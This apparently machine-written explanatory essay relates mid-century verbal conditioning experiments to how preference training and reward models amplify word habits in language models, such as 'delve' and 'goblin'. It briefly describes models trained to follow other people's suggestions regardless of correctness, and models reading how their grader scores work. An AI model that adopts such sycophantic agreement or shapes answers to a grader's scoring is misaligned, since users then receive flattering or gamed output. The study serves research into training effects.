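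He and Stuart Oskamp gave students 110 picture cards to sort into two piles. Cards showing a single object belonged on the right and cards showing several belonged on the left. Two of the groups had to state aloud the rule they were following before placing each card. One group heard "right" for putting the card in the correct pile, whatever rule they had stated. The other heard "right" for stating the correct rule, wherever they put the card. Once the students had given ten correct responses in a row, the experimenters began to say "wrong" after four out of every ten correct responses.

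Under this treatment, the rules students stated and the way they placed cards seemed to diverge. Students rewarded for stating the rule stated a correct version on 94 per cent of trials but placed only 77 per cent of cards correctly. Those rewarded for placing cards placed 72 per cent correctly but stated a correct version of the rule on only 48 per cent of trials. Verplanck concluded that people's stated rules do not fully control what they do.

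According to Dixon, Dulany showed in 1963 that the finding was a statistical artifact. Part of the problem is that, with only two piles, a student following a wrong rule will still put about half the cards in the correct one by luck. If the second group always followed their stated rules, they should have placed about 74 per cent of the cards correctly, close to the 72 per cent they managed. Luck can't explain the first group's errors, some of which might have come from disagreement about whether, say, a horse and rider are one object or two.

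Another of Verplanck's experiments has held up better as a warning about interviews. He told 25 people that a simple rule made each picture in a series a "plus" or a "minus", and asked them to mark each picture and find the rule. There was no rule, and the experimenters answered "right" or "wrong" on a fixed schedule, regardless of what people had marked. They answered "right" much more often than "wrong". At the end, all 25 people reported having been certain of a rule.

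This result complicates both sides' arguments. If people can be certain of a rule that doesn't exist, a confident answer in an interview is weak evidence of what had led to approval. But the result also shows how readily people look for a rule when someone keeps telling them they are right, which makes it less plausible that Greenspoon's speakers heard repeated murmurs without forming any theory about them.

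### Experiments that left less room for working it out

Taffel's cards come one at a time, and a speaker can use the pause between them to think about what "good" was for. Dixon and Oakes (1965) had some people name colours during the pauses. These people learned as much as the others did, though they should have learned less if learning depended on working out a rule. How much they learned was not significantly related to their answers about awareness, whereas people with free pauses had learned more if they could say what earned "good".

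Behaviourists took this as evidence that awareness was a by-product. It could also mean that naming colours interfered with remembering the rule until the interview. A speaker might notice the rule, use it for a while, and then describe it only vaguely half an hour later. The equal amount of learning is the stronger part of the result, although people can notice that "good" follows "I" without a long pause.

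Conversation is a more natural distraction. In an experiment by Centers (1963), an accomplice chatted with people in a laboratory waiting room. For one period the accomplice responded to every opinion, piece of information and question by nodding, agreeing or restating it, and then stopped. Hineline (2013), in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, reports that opinions and information rose with the approval and fell when it stopped, while questions showed no consistent change. The speakers didn't know that they were in an experiment, but they could easily have noticed that their companion enjoyed their opinions, and so offered more of them.

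Rosenfeld and Baer distracted the man they were studying by making him believe he was the experimenter. They told him to interview someone and reward a particular movement by that person. The interviewee was actually working for the researchers, and used the same movement to reward one of the interviewer's verbal prompts. The interviewee made first one prompt more common, then another, and managed seven such reversals. Rosenfeld and Baer questioned the interviewer often. He had many theories about why his efforts seemed to work only some of the time, but showed no sign of knowing that his own prompts had changed.

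This is the period's best evidence that verbal conditioning can happen without awareness. Seven reversals are hard to explain by chance or the passage of time, and the researchers asked about awareness throughout, not just at the end. But the effect didn't appear reliably in everyone they tested. At most, the evidence shows that approval can change some people's choice of words without their noticing.

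Other promising cases had less to do with choosing words to please a listener. Bulgarella describes an experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe (1955), who gave people electric shocks for their first replies to certain words and again whenever they repeated those replies. People with high and low awareness dropped the shocked replies at about the same rate. The highly aware people also slowed down at those words, and said this was because they were holding back one answer and searching for another. The others did not slow down, which suggests that they were doing something different. Hefferline and colleagues (1959) let people escape an unpleasant noise with a thumb twitch too small to see. People learned to make the twitch without realising that they were doing anything.

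A person can't easily form an intention about a twitch they don't know they are making. But speakers hear every word they say, and the approval follows within about a second, so the rule is easy to discover unless something obscures it. Dixon describes an experiment by Kanfer and colleagues (1961) that varied how obvious the rule was. When the researchers rewarded mildly hostile words over neutral ones, some people learned without awareness. When the hostile words were intense, people learned more, but nobody learned without awareness.

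### Thaver's hostile verbs

Thaver (1966) asked whether awareness mattered for the spread of a habit as well as for learning it. Ninety-six students made sentences from cards that each offered a hostile and a neutral verb. After fifteen cards, the experimenter began to say "good" to half of the students whenever they chose a hostile verb, and to the other half whenever they chose a neutral one. Half of each group named colours between cards.

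The experimenter then claimed to need time for some calculations and invited the students to earn extra credit in a short, separate study of personality. They went to another room and wrote stories about two pictures. Judges scored each verb in the stories for hostility. The students answered written questions about both tasks only after writing the stories.

By these answers, 23 of the 96 students knew which verbs had earned approval. They responded to approval somewhat more strongly than the other 73, but the other 73 had learned too. Among those 73, students rewarded for hostile verbs came to use more hostile verbs than students rewarded for neutral ones. A difference that large would occur less than one time in a thousand if reward had no effect. Naming colours made no difference to learning or awareness. The intentions that students reported did not predict their performance in the way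 Dulany's theory required, although Thaver had not used Dulany's questionnaire.

Students rewarded for using hostile verbs also wrote more hostile stories. This effect was no larger among students who knew what was being rewarded, and seeing a connection between the two tasks made no significant difference. Thaver concluded that both the learning and its spread to the stories could happen automatically.

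The evidence for learning is stronger than the evidence about what the students knew. They answered the questions after fifteen minutes on something else, so some may have forgotten a rule they had used. Others may have followed a correlated hypothesis, such as that the experimenter liked dramatic sentences. With only 23 aware students, divided between two kinds of reward, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of awareness on the stories.

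The spread is open to the same doubt as the drawings of buildings, since the students may simply have had hostile verbs on their minds. That possibility weakens Thaver's case for automatic conditioning, but it makes the result more useful for thinking about hidden objectives. A habit can apparently carry over to a new task, in another room and for a different purpose, without the person adopting a goal that covers both tasks.

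### People who knew the rule and didn't report it

All these studies relied on people to report what they knew. Richman, Riddle and colleagues (1970), in *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*, tested whether people would do so. Before the experiment, an accomplice posing as someone who had just finished it chatted with each of eighty students. The accomplice told half of them that the experimenter seemed to want sentences with "I" or "We". All the students then did Taffel's task and had the kind of detailed interview that Spielberger's group used.

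Eleven of the forty students who had heard the rule did not report it. The interviewers classed 72.5 per cent of the informed students as aware, against 65 per cent of the uninformed ones, which is not a significant difference. The last thirty sentences had gone unrewarded, so some students may have forgotten the rule or lost interest in it. The accomplice had also told them, "Better not say I told you about it", and some probably kept quiet for that reason.

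It hardly matters to the dispute which explanation is right, because an interviewer using the best available questions would have counted eleven people as unaware even though they had heard the rule shortly before the experiment. If any of them said "I" more often because of the rule, they would have seemed to have learned automatically.

The informed students also used more "I" and "We" sentences during the first twenty cards, before anyone had said "good", so the information alone had changed their choice of words. Richman and colleagues suggested that cooperative people may be more likely both to supply the words the experimenter wants and to answer the interviewer's questions fully. In that case, awareness and learning would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

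Page (1969) found a similar willingness to help in experiments that tried to condition attitudes towards nonsense syllables. Some people worked out how the experimenter expected them to rate the syllables, and most of these people chose to cooperate rather than resist.

### What a valid test has to ask

Brewer (1972), a psychologist on the cognitive side, argued that there was no convincing evidence of unconscious, automatic conditioning of any kind in adult humans. Brewer sent the paper to every member of the psychology department at the University of Illinois with a letter, *Dear Colleague*, and published it as a book chapter in 1974. Brewer also wanted the department to focus on higher mental processes instead of conditioning, and later recalled that the letter had made his tenure decision very close.

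Hineline, a behaviour analyst, complains that cognitive psychologists later accepted unconscious memory and attitudes without noticing that this contradicted their earlier criticism. The contradiction is less sharp than Hineline suggests, because one can believe that much mental processing is unconscious and still doubt that people learn what prompts a murmur without noticing anything about it.

Shanks and St John (1994) turned the old complaints about interviews into two conditions for a valid test of awareness. Under the *information criterion*, the test must cover the information that changed the person's behaviour. Greenspoon's interview fails this criterion if his speakers were trying to stay in one category, because he was checking for mentions of plural nouns. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, the test must be able to detect all the relevant knowledge the person has. Levin's short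 interview failed this criterion because it missed sixteen of nineteen people.

A test that meets both conditions can still be given too late or suggest the answer, and a more thorough test may be more likely to suggest it. This is one reason later researchers tried to control what people knew instead of only asking about it. The same problems arise when someone asks a language model to report its own word habits.

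*I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* (Weidemann et al., 2016) took this approach with classical conditioning, in which one event signals another regardless of what the learner does. Certain images signalled a puff of air to the eye, and the experimenters tested whether people would begin to blink at those images and not at others. Many people paid attention to the images over many trials but never noticed the connection, and they did not learn to blink selectively. When the experimenters told people about the connection, both awareness and selective blinking increased sharply.

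The experimenters changed what people knew, and the learning followed. This partly answers Greenspoon's question of whether knowledge or learning comes first, at least for blinking. It doesn't prove that knowledge is always necessary, and blinking is different from choosing words. But blinking is among the most automatic human behaviours, so learning without awareness should have been relatively easy to find there.

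In *Unconscious Conditioning*, Greenwald and De Houwer (2017) found some unconscious learning. De Houwer had publicly doubted that it existed, and agreed to be a co-author only if his own laboratory in Ghent could replicate the effect, which it did. In fourteen experiments, people saw familiar names or words and pressed a key to classify them, for example as male or female. A meaningless string of consonants, such as DHJF, appeared just before each name or word. During training, one string always preceded male names and another preceded female names. The strings appeared for at most 75 milliseconds, and patterns shown before and sometimes after them made them invisible to most people.

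The experimenters then broke the connection, so that either string could precede either kind of name. People who had to answer very fast were more accurate when the string came before the kind of name it used to precede, so they had learned something from strings that most of them couldn't see. The effect appeared only when the string was on the screen for most of the brief interval before the name.

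In six further experiments, the strings were easy to see and appeared 375 milliseconds before the name. Learning was strongly related to awareness of the connection, and people who were unaware of it did not learn. These conditions are much closer to Greenspoon's, where the murmur was audible and the speakers were unhurried. Taken together, the experiments support unconscious learning in general but provide little support for it in verbal conditioning.

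In 2021, Skora and colleagues concluded that people also need awareness to learn which actions are rewarded, because participants failed to learn from cues they could not consciously see. That research hid the cue, though, whereas Greenspoon's speakers could hear every murmur and only the rule was hidden. Psychologists also still disagree about how to test for awareness. In 2023, researchers studying how people come to like things they have seen paired with pleasant ones reported that a common way of separating aware from unaware learning was biased against finding the unaware kind.

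People can respond to approval without being able to name the category the experimenter has in mind, as Dulany's speakers did. But in the groups that were questioned more carefully, most of the learning came from people who knew something useful about the reward. Whether anyone learned to choose particular words without any useful rule depends on how they were tested. Many people seem to have done so when the interview is short, but almost none when it is long. Rosenfeld and Baer's interviewer is a good candidate, but there are few others.

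People in verbal conditioning studies seem to have changed their word use mainly because they guessed what the listener wanted and were willing to supply it. That is closer to reward-seeking than to a fixed habit, so these studies are a poor precedent for the idea that reward instills word habits automatically. Training can change a language model's word use without the model making any such guess.

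## How does a small reward become a strong word habit?

People comparing texts may prefer the ones with a certain word only slightly more often than chance, yet a model trained on their choices can end up using the word many times as often as before. The reward model learns to score responses with the word slightly higher. Reinforcement learning can then make those responses much more likely, because a difference in score multiplies a response's probability instead of adding to it.

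### From preferences to scores

Researchers call the usual rule linking gaps in score to raters' choices the Bradley-Terry formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out as part of the standard method. If response A has a score of a and response B a score of b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(b) leaves only the gap, a − b.

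The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' choices. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that raters choose A divided by the chance that they choose B. If they choose A 52.4 per cent of the time, the gap is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. Juzek and Ward found this preference in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing whole abstracts with more or fewer overused words, so applying it to a single word is only an illustration.

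### From scores to probabilities

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average score − β × drift

Drift is how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β (beta) sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best policy would write only the top-scoring response, even if others were nearly as good.

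To find the best policy with the penalty, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. The average score rises in proportion to a − b. Let a response's growth be its new probability divided by its old one. The penalty then rises in proportion to β times the logarithm of A's growth minus the logarithm of B's. At the best policy these two changes must cancel out, or another small move would improve it. A's growth divided by B's growth must therefore equal exp((a − b)/β). Since this holds for every pair of responses to a prompt,

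new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, we divide every result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula whether the score comes from human preferences or from programs that check answers. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a method that skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but aims at the same best policy.

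The formula for whole responses leads to one for single words. Split each response's score into a bonus, δ (delta), which it gets only if it contains "goblin", and a remainder, q, for everything else. Then add up the new probabilities of all the responses with "goblin" and divide by the total for those without it. The result is

new odds of the word = old odds × exp(δ/β) × M

where M is the average of exp(q/β) over the starting model's responses with the word, divided by the same average over its responses without the word.

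So a word can become more common in two ways. It can earn reward directly, in which case exp(δ/β) is greater than one, or it can benefit indirectly by tending to appear in responses that score well for other reasons, in which case M is greater than one. Because M averages exponentials, the highest-scoring responses affect it most. A word that appears in a few outstanding answers can therefore become more common even if the answers containing it are mediocre on average.

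### Reward for the word itself

If responses with and without the word are otherwise equally good, M is one and only the bonus changes the word's odds. With a bonus of 0.096, training multiplies those odds by 2.6 when β is 0.1, by 6.8 when β is 0.05, and by about 120 when β is 0.02. The raters' preference is equally slight in all three cases, but each halving of β squares the multiplier. When β is 0.02, a word that used to appear in one response per thousand would appear in about 11 per cent of responses.

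These values of β are illustrative. Developers choose β to suit their training, and they often rescale the scores. Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling β.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a similar amplification with formatting instead of words. The researchers added a small number of examples favouring bold text to a reward model's training data, equal to 1.4 per cent of the original data. They then used the reward model to train a version of Llama 3 that already tended to use bold text, and it used even more afterwards. A reward model trained without the added examples also strengthened the habit, but by less, so removing those examples would not have prevented the increase.

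### Reward for the company a word keeps

Now suppose the grader gives no points for the word "goblin" but gives one extra point to every playful response. Ten per cent of the starting model's responses are playful. "Goblin" appears in 2 per cent of the playful responses and 0.1 per cent of the others, or 0.29 per cent of all responses.

With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each playful response by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. After rescaling, playful responses make up about 45 per cent of the total, up from 10 per cent. Goblins still appear in 2 per cent of them, because the grader gives all playful responses the same reward. The overall rate of goblin mentions is now 45 per cent of 2 per cent plus 55 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or about 0.96 per cent. That is more than three times the original rate, even though the grader gives no extra reward for mentioning goblins.

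This growth has a ceiling, since even if every response became playful, only 2 per cent of them would mention goblins. A direct bonus can break through the ceiling because it also changes which playful responses the model prefers. Adding a bonus of one point for the word takes the overall rate to about 6.7 per cent. The difference is much greater with a weaker penalty:

| What earns one point | Rate of "goblin" at β = 0.5 | Rate of "goblin" at β = 0.1 |
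|---|---|---|
| Playfulness only | 0.96% | 2.0% |
| The word only | 2.1% | 98.5% |
| Both, one point each | 6.7% | 99.8% |

The 2 per cent ceiling would be higher if the grader scored some kinds of playful response above others. If it scored fairy-tale metaphors above puns, goblins would become more common among playful responses too, even though the word itself would earn no bonus. Developers can also push a word past the ceiling by reusing the model's outputs as training data.

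### Separating the word from its company

Comparing average scores doesn't separate the two routes. In the example where only playfulness earns a point, 69 per cent of the starting model's goblin responses are playful, compared with about 10 per cent of the rest. The goblin responses therefore score about 0.59 points higher on average, and an auditor could conclude that the grader rewards goblins directly. Comparing only answers to the same question doesn't solve the problem, because one answer can be playful and another plain. When OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins, it compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, so the difference it found combines the effects of both routes.

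An auditor can isolate the bonus with a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in the word or feature under test. The auditor takes one response, changes only "goblin" to "bug", and has the grader score both versions. The change in score is δ for that response, because q is the same in both.

Keeping everything else the same can be hard. If the goblin was the only joke in the response, replacing it with "bug" also makes the response less playful. Replacing it with an equally whimsical creature would help show whether the grader favours goblins in particular. For broader features, such as sentiment or complexity, researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the whole response, which may change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, warn that such rewrites can badly bias the estimate. They correct for this by rewriting twice, so that both texts they compare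 contain the rewriter's incidental changes.

A feature's bonus can also depend on what else is in the response. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted formatting from about 18,500 responses and measured how far the reward model's score fell. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops. Using a single δ for every response is therefore a simplification.

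### One update at a time

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it continued until no further improvement was possible. In practice, training makes many small changes, usually by a method called policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt.

In the earlier example, a model that has written "there is a little" gives "bug" a probability of 60 per cent and "goblin" 0.1 per cent. The model calculates these probabilities from raw scores. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the push one update gives to the chosen word's score is proportional to one minus the word's probability. In equally successful responses, "goblin" would get a push of 0.999 and "bug" 0.4. Rare words therefore get bigger pushes, but less often, because the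 model seldom uses them.

Averaged over many samples, these pushes change a word's rate by roughly the step size times the *covariance* between the word and the reward. For a word that is either present or absent, the covariance is

p × (1 − p) × (average score with the word − average score without it)

where p is the share of responses that contain the word. In the playful example, this is 0.0029 × 0.9971 × 0.59, or about 0.0017. With a step size of 0.1, one update would raise the rate by about 0.017 percentage points. That seems tiny, but it is 6 per cent of the current rate, and while the gap in scores lasts, the growth compounds like interest. As playful responses take over, the responses without goblins become nearly as playful as those with them. The gap then closes and the growth stops at the 2 per cent ceiling.

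If p is zero, the covariance is zero, however much the grader would like the word. Similarly, the Harvard students who never said an adverb gave their visitors no adverbs to approve of. A language model rarely gives any word a probability of exactly zero, but training uses a limited number of samples, so a rare word may never appear. In 250,000 responses, a word that appears in one response per million has only about a 22 per cent chance of appearing at all, whereas "goblin", at 0.29 per cent, would appear about 725 times. An unsampled word can still become more common as a side effect, because the model uses the same internal numbers for all words. Rewarding "goblin" might make "gremlin" slightly more likely, but the grader cannot reward "gremlin" until the model writes it.

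Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, habits also spread from one prompt to another. OpenAI's training encouraged mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but they also appeared without it. The formula for the best policy misses this spread because it treats each prompt separately, with no change where the reward favours no response over another.

### Does the covariance predict what models learn?

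*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) borrows the covariance rule from evolutionary biology, where it is called the Price equation. A trait can spread because it tends to occur in animals that have many offspring for other reasons. The paper calls the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking".

In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a suggested answer from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied between training runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. In later tests with wrong suggestions, five of the nine models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. None of the models trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time did so. When suggestions were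 usually right during training, agreeing with them usually earned the reward.

The equation closely matched the growth of this habit because Soubki and colleagues calculated each step's covariance from the model's probabilities before and after the step, which makes the equation true by definition. It accounts for changes that have already happened but doesn't predict new ones.

Wang and colleagues forecast how training would change a policy's responses. They made eight versions of a reward model by altering how much it valued headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training a policy on each version, they sampled responses from the policy and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in score. They excluded two versions that made responses grow uncontrollably long. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes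 for which its forecasts agreed across starting models. It also explained 82 per cent of the changes in headings, list markers and length.

Forecasts based on minimal pairs explained only 50 per cent of the change. Most of the shortfall was in length, where they explained 7 per cent and the covariance explained 84 per cent. When the reward model scored headings higher, the longer responses that contained them also scored higher, and deleting the headings doesn't reveal that. Minimal pairs are therefore the right way to test what a grader rewards, but they predict the policy's behaviour poorly because they leave out this indirect effect. The evidence comes from formatting in one small model, and words may behave differently.

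These experiments also suggest that the formula for the best policy exaggerates the effect of ordinary training. With β at 0.005, policies had moved only about a quarter as far after 200 updates as 1/β implies. If a word's log odds moved only a quarter as far as predicted, a 120-fold increase would be only about threefold. The formula also predicts that raising the penalty β from 0.0025 to 0.01 would cut the eventual growth in formatting to a quarter, but the growth fell only to about half. In the first 30 updates, β made almost no difference.

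A habit can also grow by luck. Suppose two opening phrases are equally good and equally common, but one happens to appear in five of a prompt's correct answers and the other in three. Training makes all eight answers more likely relative to the wrong ones, so the first phrase gains more and is more likely to appear next time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding more of whichever colour is drawn, which can lead to one colour dominating. Some word habits may therefore not reflect any grader's preference.

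### Hearing approval and being changed by it

Greenspoon's speakers had certainly heard the murmur, so psychologists could argue about whether they understood it. A language model in ordinary training does not observe its reward. The score only changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it, after it has finished a response, and the changed model then produces the next one.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) demonstrated this kind of learning with pairs of identical copies of a small model that had learned to answer B and then A in a two-turn game. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for that sequence and seldom for any other. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The prompt mentioned that a reward would follow the second turn, but the reward itself affected the model only by changing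 its weights.

The copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games. Their twins received the same number of rewards regardless of their answers, and gave the sequence in only 634. The difference therefore came from whether the rewards depended on the answers. The twins drifted towards answering A twice, which avoided a small penalty for starting with B. Schulz's copies kept their habit without any murmur to interpret.

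A person who hears approval and guesses the rule behind it can start using a word they hadn't said before, or refuse to follow the rule. A model can't decline an update after the grader has scored its response. It can influence the update only through its responses, because the update can only work with what the model has already written.

Some training does let the model read something about its grader, such as the results of the tests it must pass or instructions on how its work will be scored. The model can then respond to this information, as the students did. If the model tends to make a particular guess about what the grader rewards before writing high-scoring answers, an update can also make that guess more likely. Rewards can still instil a word habit without any such guess.

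## Where do a reward model's word preferences come from?

A reward model's preference for certain words can come from the people whose choices it learns from, the language model that developers built it from, or accidents in its training data. The obvious explanation is that people liked the words, but the direct evidence for this is fairly weak.

### The "delve" puzzle

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific papers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. That would explain how the words got into the papers, but not why the models favoured them.

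Juzek and Ward (2024) made a first attempt at an answer in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They skipped words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and stopped once they had 50 others. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

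The frequency of these words in ChatGPT's training data may not explain why it uses them so often. Juzek and Ward couldn't inspect that data, but the words were far rarer in scientific preprints, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version, which had been through post-training. This suggests that something in post-training is responsible, although ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in much more than these 21 words.

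Finally, they asked people online to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The result was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence.

### Before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025) compared Llama 3.2 Base, a small language model, with Llama 3.2 Instruct, the same model after post-training that included direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.). They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had both versions continue each first half.

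Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and all but one of them were also more common in Instruct's continuations than in the second halves the scientists wrote.

The largest percentage increases are unreliable because Base rarely used the words in question. Base wrote about 2.3 million words, so its rate of 0.6 per million for "nuanced" amounts to one or two uses, and a single extra use could have roughly halved the increase. The figure for "underscore" is more reliable. "Radar" rose by 2,590 per cent only because several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct kept using the word while Base did not.

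The two versions differ in more than preference training, because Instruct had also learned to follow instructions, use tools and avoid harmful answers. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to make a model overuse words. But if the example answers that Instruct learned to imitate often used "nuanced" and "underscore", it could have picked up the habit from them. Comparing the same model after each stage of training would separate the two explanations.

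### Did raters prefer the words?

Juzek and Ward then tested the raters' side of the explanation. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any that contained the best-known "AI words", such as "delve", and scored the rest by how many Instruct-favoured words they contained, giving more weight to words whose frequency had increased more. They chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of about the same length.

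AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used. Ninety per cent were from Africa. Each person chose the abstract they preferred in 20 of the pairs.

The analysis excluded 187 of the 400 participants. Of these, 158 failed checks hidden in the texts, such as an instruction to click the left button. Another 18 repeatedly answered too fast to have read the abstracts, and 11 rated too few. The remaining participants supplied 4,039 ratings out of a possible 8,000. Excluding careless participants is normal, but paid raters at AI companies may be careless too, and the experiment can't show what careless raters prefer.

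The remaining participants chose the abstract richer in the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time. If the ratings were independent coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would happen only about twice in a thousand experiments. But the ratings all came from about 200 people and covered the same 30 pairs. Ratings by one person or of one pair tend to be similar, so these were probably not independent.

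Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for this and reported a highly significant result, but their test compares the preference with zero rather than with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. A slight preference is still plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the headline figure suggests.

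Participants also chose the richer abstract less often when it contained "nuanced", the most overused word (46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and judging from the overall figures, only about eight pairs contained the word. The researchers suggest that "nuanced" may have stuck out to participants, as "delve" had. If so, people recruited after chatbots became common may have learned to distrust these words, which would make them an imperfect stand-in for the raters who taught the models to use them.

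If the preference is real, it may be for something that accompanies the words rather than the words themselves. The two abstracts in each pair were written separately on the same subject, so the one with more of these words could also have had smoother sentences or a more confident tone. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern of this kind, but minimal pairs, which differ only in the words being tested, would have been a better check.

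### Why would raters prefer them?

In 2024, some commentators suggested that "delve" came from the raters' own dialects, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found no variety in which their 21 words were especially common. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the collection had only about a million words for most varieties. In samples that small, a difference between three uses per million words and one could easily be due to chance. Their later experiment couldn't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States.

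The raters' age is another possible source. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Juzek and Ward suggest the models may have sped up an ordinary generational change in word use. That could explain why raters slightly preferred these words, but amplification during training would have to explain the size of the increase.

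Alternatively, the rating task itmay create the preference. A rater who has to judge an unfamiliar scientific text quickly may take "intricate" or "underscore" as a sign that the writer is competent. If so, the same rater might not favor these words when reading at leisure. Researchers could test this by giving some raters more time, or by paying them to spot errors, and seeing whether the preference shrinks. The experiment may have hidden such an effect because the researchers excluded the people who skimmed most.

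Raters may also favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that, among equally correct responses, raters tend to prefer those to which a base model gives a higher probability. Even a reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would therefore favour conventional answers. This explains bland prose better than it explains "nuanced", because Llama Base hardly ever wrote that word.

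*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation from single words to a whole construction, correcting oneself for emphasis, as in "this isn't a setback, it's a beginning". It argues that if preference training can make a model overuse a word, it can also make it overuse a construction, but acknowledges that this is an inference. It compares people with post-trained models but not base models, so it can't show when the habit arose. The pattern is also common in advertising and motivational posts, which models are trained on in large quantities before any rater sees their answers.

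### Scoring every one-word answer

Experiments with raters can't show what a reward model has learned from them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten openly available reward models directly. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it can turn up favourites that no one would have thought to test.

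One Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity" and "sonder" (a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

The researchers also had the models score about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. Two reward models typically agreed on which of two items ranked higher a little over three-quarters of the time. A reward model and the website's voters agreed a little under two-thirds of the time, though the voters were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words. Five models gave "Unconditional love" the highest score, while one gave it to "Sports bra" and another to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. All ten models ranked well on the same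 benchmark, so a developer who replaced one with another could change which words training encourages without seeing much difference in the benchmark score.

Some of the lowest scores went to words for minority groups. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" near the bottom, below most fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that raters reject. The reward model would then give the word a low score because of those responses, even if no rater had objected to the word itself. The same error in the opposite direction, crediting a word for the highly rated responses it appears in, can make a policy overuse "goblin".

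The models also tended to score common words higher. Eight of the ten did so when asked for the greatest thing ever, all ten when asked for the best, and seven when asked for the worst. But common English words are often positive, and positive words are better answers to the first two questions. When the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the link between commonness and score was significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Positivity may therefore explain much of the link for "greatest" and "best", but the link for "worst" is harder to explain that way.

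Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference for common words comes from the base model and may contribute to generic writing. That preference can't easily explain the habit of using words like "delve", which were rare to begin with.

The method's main weakness is that it tests words as complete answers. A high score for "freedom" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is doesn't show that the reward model would favour an essay on tax law for mentioning freedom. The researchers also searched for high-scoring longer answers, and found ungrammatical strings of praise and emoji that a chatbot is unlikely to write. To learn how a word affects the scores of ordinary responses, an auditor still needs minimal pairs made from them.

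### What the base model passes on

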